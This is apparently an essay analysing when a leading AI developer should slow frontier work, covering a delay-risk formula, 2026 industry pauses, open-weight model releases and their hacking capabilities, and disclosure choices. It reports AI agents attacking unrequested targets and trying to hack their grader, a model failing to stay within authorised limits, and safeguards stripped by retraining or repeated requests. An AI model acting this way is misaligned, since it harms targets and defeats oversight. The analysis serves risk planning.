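A longer delay (2) is better than a shorter one (1) if the benefit of extending exceeds the harm. The benefit is (1 − *q*₂)(*pL*₁ − *pL*₂), the extra safety multiplied by the chance that the leader is still first. The harm is (*q*₂ − *q*₁)(*pR* − *pL*₁), the extra chance of losing the race multiplied by how much worse the rival is. Extending the delay from three months to six has a benefit of 0.65 × 0.03 = 0.0195 and a harm of 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, so the leader should stop at three.

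The answer changes if followers depend on the leader, because a rival with less to copy catches up more slowly. If *q* at six months is only 0.15, the total risk is 0.147 and a six-month delay is best. The two delays are equally good when *q* at six months is 0.25. Six months is better than no delay unless *q* exceeds about 0.47.

The rival's carelessness matters as much as its speed. If *pR* is 0.20, so that the rival is as careful as the leader would have been without any delay, the total is 0.148 after a six-month delay and 0.155 after three months, even with the higher *q*. Someone who also fears what an authoritarian government would do with AI that works as intended might count that use as a catastrophe too and set *pR* at 0.50. The total is then 0.215 with no delay, 0.185 after three months and 0.253 after six, so a six-month delay becomes worse than none, but a three-month delay is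 still better.

80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, as saying that with a lead of only six to nine months over China, "every month counts". Each month does count, but delay has benefits as well as drawbacks. In the first three months of the original example, delay loses half a percentage point through the rival's better chances and gains four and a half through the leader's extra care. Sacks's conclusion would follow if *q* rose steeply from the first month, or if the extra time did little for safety.

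In the table, the leader also chooses its delay only once. A real company could plan a six-month delay, watch its rivals and resume early if one of them came close, which makes starting a delay more attractive than it appears in the table. This only works if the leader can track its rivals' progress, which is hard when their models are unreleased.

The formula leaves out the risk that the second developer's system causes a catastrophe after the leader's has proved safe. If the leader's AI cannot protect the world from later systems, being first is worth less, and so is the care the leader takes with its own system. The formula also assumes that the leader's actions affect when rivals arrive only through *q*, so a planner has to adjust *q* to account for rivals matching or exploiting a slowdown.

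### A rival a few weeks behind

In the example the main rival is months behind, but the gaps within the United States are much smaller. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei has written that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Suppose a domestic rival is about six weeks behind the leader. It might get there first even if the leader doesn't wait, and it probably will if the leader waits three months. The next table keeps the earlier values of *pL* and uses new invented values for *q*.

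| Delay | *q* | Total risk if the rival is less careful (*pR* = 0.30) | Total risk if it is as careful as the leader without a delay (*pR* = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.200 |
| 3 months | 0.75 | 0.263 | 0.188 |
| 6 months | 0.90 | 0.282 | 0.192 |

Every extension of the slowdown makes things worse if the rival is careless. If the rival is as careful as the leader, waiting three months still helps, but by little more than one percentage point, because someone else's system decides the outcome three times out of four.

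If the domestic rival joins the slowdown, *q* goes back to the values set by the foreign rival, and whichever of the two American companies arrives first has used the time. A three-month delay then gives a total risk of 0.165, compared with 0.240 in the unrestrained race. The agreement lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points, almost twice what the leader gained from waiting in the original example. A leader with a close competitor at home should therefore put more effort into getting that competitor to join than into choosing how long to pause.

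### Published judgments about the inputs

Nobody has measured *pL*, but a few people have published guesses. In an early 2026 response to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an earlier essay by Amodei, Greenblatt put the overall chance that misaligned AI takes over at about 40%. He put it at perhaps 20% in a scenario he called optimistic for Anthropic, where the company has a three-month lead. He thought the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, well spent on safety, but he did not expect anyone to have one.

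The worlds with 40% and 20% risk differ in who is ahead and how careful that company is, as well as in the three-month lead, so the difference between the two figures can't be attributed to the lead alone. In his ranking of plans, Greenblatt put the risk at 7% under Plan A, which gains about ten years through international cooperation. If risk fell in a straight line from 20% with three months to 7% with ten years, each extra month would remove only about a tenth of a percentage point. In the invented example, each of the first three months removes more than one and a half points.

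The early months of a delay probably lower *pL* more than the later ones, so a straight line understates the benefit of a short delay. But the comparison shows how much the answer depends on the shape of the curve. If a month of delay lowers *pL* by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the rival is ten points more dangerous than the leader, waiting is worthwhile only while *q* rises by less than about one point a month.

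Amodei is more hopeful about a short slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

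He claims that "even an extra year or two" to advance alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He argues for this but gives no estimate. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he writes, models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Current models can do both, which makes them good subjects for research.

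Amodei also limits how much slowing he would accept. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposes any slowdown that lets Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Qian attributes to him the stronger claim that the lead over authoritarian states determines the length of the slowdown. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely.

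He therefore wants a slowdown of one to two years but believes the lead is only six to twelve months, so something else would have to make up the difference. His proposals might do this in two ways. He supports limits on chip sales to China and action against distillation, and Anthropic has claimed that such measures could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as long as the slowdown he wants. He also hopes that the United States can coordinate with China on safety. Without either of these, the slowdown would fit within the lead only if the Chinese follower slowed down as well, for instance because it had less to copy.

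Critics disagree about which of the two numbers is wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown. He thinks the American lead is nowhere near that long, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

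Mowshowitz thinks instead that Amodei underrates the lead. He doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up, and he considers the danger manageable. He also asks, as Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten had, whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The answer would separate Amodei's worry about rivals from his other reasons for limiting a slowdown. If he would still refuse, *q* isn't what limits the slowdown he is willing to accept.

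ChinaTalk reaches a conclusion close to Mowshowitz's from a different argument. It holds that the United States may not need a deal with China in order to regulate, because Chinese progress depends partly on American models. In the formula, this is the case in which *q* stays at 0.15 after six months.

### Announced pauses and real delays

The delay in the formula is how much later dangerous AI arrives than it otherwise would. A company can announce a six-week pause and delay dangerous AI by much less, because work continues elsewhere in the company.

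Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has a quantitative model of how fast AI will automate AI research. In that model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects the smaller-scale research still under way to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

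Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic followed this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Each new model would start helping to build its successor later, so the delays would accumulate.

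Amodei's proposed law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

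The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Lifland's lower figures suggest that the waits would overlap with work the company has to do anyway.

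Anthropic's measures may still reduce risk by more than these delays suggest. UA.News reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These steps could lower *pL* while hardly delaying Anthropic's next dangerous model. Better security also lowers *q* directly, since a rival that cannot steal the weights has to build its own.

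### What safety rules cost

Scott Alexander has argued that safety rules would use up little of America's lead. One way to check is to use the conversion behind the Institute for Progress estimate, which counts each doubling of computing power as 3.25 months of lead. If testing and paperwork used up 1% of a developer's computing power, the lead would shrink by 3.25 × log₂(1/0.99) months, or about a day and a half. If they used up 10%, it would shrink by about 15 days. A planner could accept either loss if the lead were six months or more.

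This calculation covers rules that use up money, staff or computing power, but not a 60 to 90-day waiting period, which is meant to delay companies. If only American companies observed the waiting period and Chinese companies kept their pace, Lifland's three and a half to five months of delay would take away about 30% to 80% of a lead of six to twelve months. Followers that learn from American models would also slow down somewhat, so the lead would shrink by less than that.

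How much a safety rule shortens the leader's lead therefore depends on the rule. Independent testing that runs alongside development shortens it very little, and a wait before release need not shorten the developer's internal lead. Only a rule that slows development itself, including the use of new models for research, shortens the lead substantially.

### When to spend the lead

Karnofsky's Magma uses its lead once it is within reach of transformative AI. The usual reason to wait until then is that safety research works better on models that resemble the dangerous ones. Amodei makes this argument about 2023, and he thinks the right time has now come. Waiting also lets the company use more capable AI for the safety research.

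However, a saved lead lasts for less time once AI speeds up research on both sides. If research becomes five times as fast, a five-week lead shrinks to one week, and that week has to do as much good as five weeks now. AI that can run safety experiments might make this possible for some work, but it is less likely where people have to understand a strange result or governments have to decide what to do about it.

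Greenblatt writes that democracies could in principle use only as much computing power on capabilities as their adversaries do and put the rest into safety, which he thinks would allow a moderate slowdown. But people will most want to slow down once AI has fully automated AI research. Progress will naturally be much faster then, so cutting computing power to a fifth or a tenth may not gain much calendar time.

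The lead could also grow if the leader's AI speeds up only the leader's own research, as in *AI 2027*, which is a reason to save the lead for later. But Greenblatt doubted that either side could hold a meaningful lead without much better security. A lead saved for the end is worth nothing if someone steals the weights before then, so it makes sense to use some of it early on security. Anthropic says that one of the two purposes of its six-week postponement is to protect the weights.

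A plan to slow down just before dangerous AI arrives also depends on recognising when that point is near. Häggström compares this to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is, and concludes that one should stop the car. Even if one rejects that conclusion, the less certain a company is about when dangerous AI will arrive, the less it should rely on slowing down at the last moment.

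A waiting period after each new model avoids having to choose a single date for a slowdown. It hardly slows companies while AI contributes little to AI research, and slows them more as that contribution grows. Lifland also sees value in trying it early, because companies can practise before much depends on it.

In the formula, saving the lead is better if a month spent later reduces *pL* by enough to outweigh the shorter time available and the chance of theft. No published estimate settles whether it does. Security, and rules that take effect only as AI does more of the research, seem safest to start early, because neither requires the leader to use most of its lead at once.

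### The pauses of 2026

During 2026 several companies held back models or training runs while competitors released new models. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public from February to June, and in that time OpenAI twice raised the top public score on Epoch AI's index. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of Anthropic's announcements, Amodei later wrote that holding Mythos back had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

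After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added new safeguards. In late September it announced a broader pause. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training its latest models only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

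Amodei's first essay, on 12 September, won quick support from competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Elon Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was right but the details needed work. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

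Companies kept releasing models anyway. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google claimed the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, a Google manager had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

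The November essay then disclosed that Anthropic had postponed a pretraining run and halted general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the postponement and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the measures as experiments and does not commit to them permanently. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They supported restraint in general, as they had in September, but did not match Anthropic's postponement.

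### Why the record cannot show cause

The record doesn't support the conclusion that rivals exploited these pauses, even though Google released four models during the autumn, or that they matched them, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down.

Large models take many months to develop, so Google almost certainly began work on the Gemini 4 models before Amodei's first essay. Their release in October and November is therefore weak evidence of how Google responded to the essay. A response would show up first in the size and timing of new training runs, which companies rarely disclose.

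OpenAI and Anthropic also had a common reason to slow down. The Hugging Face attack gave every frontier developer new evidence that its own agents might misbehave, and Anthropic had found similar, less severe incidents of its own. The two companies may therefore have become more careful without either influencing the other. Government scrutiny, Anthropic's preparations for its share sale and shortages of staff or chips may also have affected what each company did and when.

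The pauses were too small to measurably affect the gap. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so stopping completely for six weeks would set a developer back about 1.6 points, and stopping for two or three days would set it back about a tenth of a point. Epoch's uncertainty interval for a single model is around ten points wide.

Outsiders also can't check some of the pauses. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the new run begin. The company's filing for its share sale on 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, which is some reason to believe that Anthropic postponed the run, but the filing doesn't show how long the company would otherwise have taken.

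Anthropic's share price is no better as evidence. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the postponement made headlines, but an index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. A planner therefore can't infer from the rise whether investors expected competitors to take advantage of the delay.

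## Allowing for open-weight releases

The delay formula treats a rival's arrival as a single event, but the consequences depend on how the rival releases its model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it permanently loses these controls if it publishes the weights. AISI points out that nobody can monitor an open model's users, repair its safeguards once someone bypasses them, or take it back, because the copies run on private machines.

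Hardware is a weaker barrier to running large open-weight models than it looks. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an IT firm's blog post, mentions a tool that runs GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model, slowly on about 25 GB of memory.

Open releases also make deals harder. Karnofsky's Magma could offer its closest competitor a merger or a share of its profits, but to prevent an open release it would have to persuade every developer able to publish a comparable model, because one release is enough. If five developers each independently had an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A leader's limits on who may use a dangerous capability therefore work only until an open model has the same capability.

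### How long the limits on Mythos Preview last

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and a bank instead of the public. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

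The table estimates how much time it would get, by adding earlier measurements of the gap to 7 April.

| Basis for the estimate | Gap | Open models match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |
| How long GPT-5 led open models in general ability | 8.5 months | Late December 2026 |
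| scaling01's forecast for Chinese models' general ability | 11 months | March 2027 |
| How long GPT-4 led Chinese models in general ability | 14 months | June 2027 |

The shorter gaps measure lags, and AISI warned that its own estimate does not predict when open models will repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Followers took 14 months to match GPT-4, which was also a large jump. In June, however, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, suggested that open models could soon have skills similar to Mythos Preview's (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

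The first serious candidate was Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model of any kind to do this only three and a half months earlier. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and the network had no active defenders.

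Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. On the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so on 20 flaws on average. It scored 32% overall. A social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* gives Mythos Preview 57.2%. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found Kimi K3 much more reliable than earlier open models, but it had no verified solutions on the hardest set of tasks.

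Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on the CyberGym test, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Z.ai measured the score itself and, as noze explains, most of the test consists of triggering known flaws. In Z.ai's own results on an 869-task test of exploitation, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks, Fable 5 solved 181 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216.

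Z.ai claims in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model more than doubles its predecessor's results on exploitation benchmarks. Doubling GLM-5.2's 24% on ExploitBench would give about 49%, close to Mythos Preview's 57%, though Z.ai may have tested under different conditions from the government institutes. If GLM-5.3 launched with the lag of six to seven months that Barry found, it would match the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

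Late in the year the testing firm Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek's for the price of one with OpenAI's.

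None of these results shows an open model matching Mythos Preview across cyber skills. By early December the limits had lasted eight months, longer than AISI's lag implied. However, a planner who waits for a single date when open models catch up will miss the skills they acquire first. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

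The restrictions themselves may have slowed followers. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on cyber ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company distilling Claude would collect few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude, as the White House alleges, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

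Even if it is right, the effect did not last long. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training, which included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Two months of this training raised the number of exploitation tasks the model solved from 29 to 105. Z.ai says the ability developed faster than it expected. A follower that can improve its models through such practice needs the leader's outputs much less.

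### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by early June, and announces about 150 more participants. The flaw count shows what the model can find, but not how many flaws the partners fixed or would have found without it.

A study summarised in the same social media post addresses the last question. It compared 13 large American firms in the programme with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. But Anthropic chose the participants, and large firms may already have been increasing their efforts. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was about 40%. Outside researchers who are paid to find flaws also moved from the 13 firms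 to other companies' software, so some of the benefit may have spread.

Finding software flaws is no longer the slowest step in fixing them. noze cites an experiment in which AI produced 759 crashes in software projects. People checked the crashes by hand and confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, about one for every 84 crashes. On 18 August, Z.ai's public register had 2,436 entries for flaws that it and its partners had found. They had disclosed 53 of these, and the rest were still under embargo, usually to give maintainers time to write a fix.

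The Firefox result makes the last step, delivering the fix to users, more urgent. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and if a model can build an exploit for $1,000, every day between publication and delivery is dangerous. A defender with eight months should therefore scan its code with the best model it can get, hire people to check the results, and deliver updates faster.

Closed frontier models have meanwhile advanced. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Both OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra as $168 over 15.4 hours. No security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better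 starting position than AISI intended. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models trail it by four to seven months, which is AISI's figure, they would have similar skills between January and April 2027. Experience with Mythos Preview suggests that open models will take longer than that to match the full set of skills, but defenders should not count on much more time before open models match any particular skill.

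Limited access also leaves out many defenders. Axios reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) notes the oddity of a Chinese open model helping an American company deal with an attack by another American company's agents.

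### Why followers publish weights, and when they might stop

A company behind the frontier has trouble charging much for its model, so it gains more from wide use. 80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese developers publish their best models, and that the six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

An Economist article carried by Hindustan Times in July 2026 shows how fast adoption can grow. In May, customers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, used the top American and Chinese laboratories' models about equally. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, to about 1.8 times that of the American models. Price is part of the reason. On one set of test tasks, the best DeepSeek model cost $0.04 per task, Kimi K3 $0.95 and Fable $2.75.

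Low prices put pressure on the leader, but they also hurt the developer that releases the open model. Any cloud company can sell access to it. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest other provider charged $0.18. A developer that pays to train a model while others undercut its price needs some other return.

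Part of what Moonshot gained was reputation. According to NDTV, Kimi K3 attracted so much attention that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers less than two days after the launch, because demand had almost used up its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the customers Moonshot cannot. Moonshot was also preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at the time of the launch. Its annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June, up from $200 million in April.

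American companies can have similar reasons. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, and Mark Zuckerberg argued that the United States should lower its barriers to open models.

These motives weaken as a follower gets close to the leader. Customers will pay for the best model, and publishing its weights gives up that revenue. A planner can look for intermediate steps, such as a longer wait between selling access and publishing weights, or more restrictive licences. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before it released the weights, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model has a custom licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence.

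Developers can also delay releasing weights for safety reasons. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after launch while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their strongest hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would use the weights, then published them.

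The Chinese government might stop open-weight releases for its own reasons. The Economist reported in July that it was considering limits on foreigners' access, which could include blocking people outside China from downloading open-weight models. The same month, Chow (2026) noted in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that Xi Jinping was calling for "openness" in AI. Z.ai's August release shows that no ban was in force then. A later ban would limit access only to future models, since foreigners would keep the ones they already had.

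Restrictions on the leader's model can also push customers towards open models. Earlier in the summer, the American government's hurried attempt to reserve Fable for American citizens made the model unavailable worldwide for three weeks. The Economist reports that many companies then examined how much they depended on a single laboratory and began to experiment with open models. Raffi Krikorian, technology chief of Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, called the episode a "shot across the bow".

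The usage figures cannot show how large this effect was, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June and cheap models were attracting customers anyway. A plan should still distinguish between stable limits and unpredictable ones. A stable rule that only vetted security teams may use hacking features affects few ordinary customers, but an unpredictable cut-off affects all of them, and the money they move to followers helps pay for the next open model.

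### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of open releases argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what attackers could do without it. That risk is small if attackers can get almost the same help from another open model, a closed model with weak safeguards or ordinary hacking tools.

Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) applies the argument to frontier models, holding that smaller open models can equal them with a better harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and coordinates its work. Its main example is the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce Mythos Preview's results in finding vulnerabilities. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) had already argued in June that limits on Mythos Preview no longer mattered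 much.

Later tests suggest that this was premature. Finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack, and a month after Uren wrote, Kimi K3 still could not complete any of the 41 browser exploits. Better harnesses would narrow the gap, but they help closed models too.

There is also some evidence that the added harm has been small so far. Many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs that researchers had seen in real use were not very good, according to GuidePoint Security's *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint said that Russian-language forums were discussing how easily hackers could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards. By August, open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports, so the added harm may not stay small for long.

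A more basic objection is that each release adds to what is already available, which makes the next one easier to justify. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly chance of a disastrous attack by one percentage point compared with the model before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds only one point. After ten releases the chance is ten points higher, although no single release looked serious by this standard.

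One remedy is to compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as what the public could use before Mythos Preview. Each developer would then have to account for the full difference between its model and that baseline. This standard is stricter, but under it the tenth developer would be held responsible for harm that the other nine had already made possible.

A planner may do better to estimate how much time defenders gain when developers hold back a release. Suppose that three followers could publish a dangerous capability six, seven and nine months after the leader. If only the fastest holds back, defenders gain one month. If the two fastest hold back, defenders gain three months, and if all three do, the capability stays restricted until a fourth developer catches up. No developer has much reason to wait alone, but a joint delay could help defenders a good deal.

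### Safeguards built into the weights

Open models would be less dangerous if their safeguards survived release. Developers usually rely on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse it by training the model further.

OpenAI tested this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model. Compared with existing open models, it might have increased biological capability slightly. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to publish. The test measures marginal risk directly, but it depends on the developer trying as hard as a determined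 attacker would.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They detected no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

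Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out texts about pathogens without making a model worse at programming, but much of what a model needs for exploits is ordinary coding skill. Filtering also doesn't stop a developer from adding hacking skills later, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks.

Tests of the leading open models in 2026 found little resistance to misuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's safeguards and security performance "mixed". The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after AISI repeated the requests a few times. Kimi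 K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. Testers did not have to remove safeguards from any of these models, so developers could improve on these results without solving the harder problem of stopping people from retraining models to remove their safeguards.

### What openness is worth

A planner who counts only the dangers of open models will overvalue restricting them. According to AISI, organisations benefit from open models because they can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them and pay only for computing power. The permanence that makes an open release dangerous also benefits users, because nobody can change or withdraw a model they depend on. A company running an open model on its own servers would have been unaffected by Fable's three weeks offline.

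Some safety research also needs the weights, because researchers have to examine or alter a model's internal workings. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open models for part of its work. Most of this research does not need the newest model, although results from weaker systems may not apply to the systems that safety plans are meant to address.

Open weights also limit the power of the few companies and governments that control the best closed systems. This matters in a plan like Karnofsky's, whose final phase deals with attempts to seize power permanently using AI that obeys its owners. But publishing weights doesn't give others the chips to run the model, so a company with sixteen times as much computing power can still run far more copies of it. Hostile groups can also download the weights as easily as anyone else.

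Most of these benefits would remain if the release were delayed, but an early release would take away defenders' time to prepare. There is little reason to delay a model that is well behind the restricted frontier. If a model would be the first to make a restricted capability public, a staged release that starts with defenders seems worth the delay, and the length of the delay should depend on how quickly they can repair the flaws the model finds. Z.ai's two-week delay was probably too short, since 98% of the flaws in its register were still undisclosed after four days.

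## Deciding what the leader should disclose

Publishing a model's weights gives away almost everything about it. Most disclosures are smaller, such as a test score, a research paper or an incident report. The leader has to decide about each one, because some help rivals catch up and some might make them more careful.

Deciding what the leader should disclose is easier if a planner separates four things it can reveal: how capable its models are, how it made them, evidence that they are dangerous, and methods for making models safer.

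Almost anyone can use information about capability. A model's score on a hacking test can help a government decide whether to act and a software company decide how urgently to fix flaws in its products. Rivals learn what is possible and how they compare, and they may invest more if the leader is further ahead than they thought.

Few people can use the leader's training methods, code and data, because doing so takes a great deal of computing power. Most of those who can are the rivals the leader is trying to stay ahead of. Disclosing this information would shorten the lead more directly than disclosing anything else except the model weights.

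Evidence of danger, such as accidents or experiments in which a model deceives its supervisors, matters most to developers and governments that doubt the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm game, firms race whatever their rival promises if the danger is too low. The leader's restraint will not sway a real rival that thinks the danger is that low, but credible evidence might. The same evidence could also attract a government or criminal group that wants a model with the abilities it reveals.

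Anyone who trains a model can use better safety methods, and rivals that adopt them become less dangerous without necessarily becoming faster. They may also rush more because they feel safer, but in Gan's model this cancels only part of the benefit.

### Openness and the option to pause

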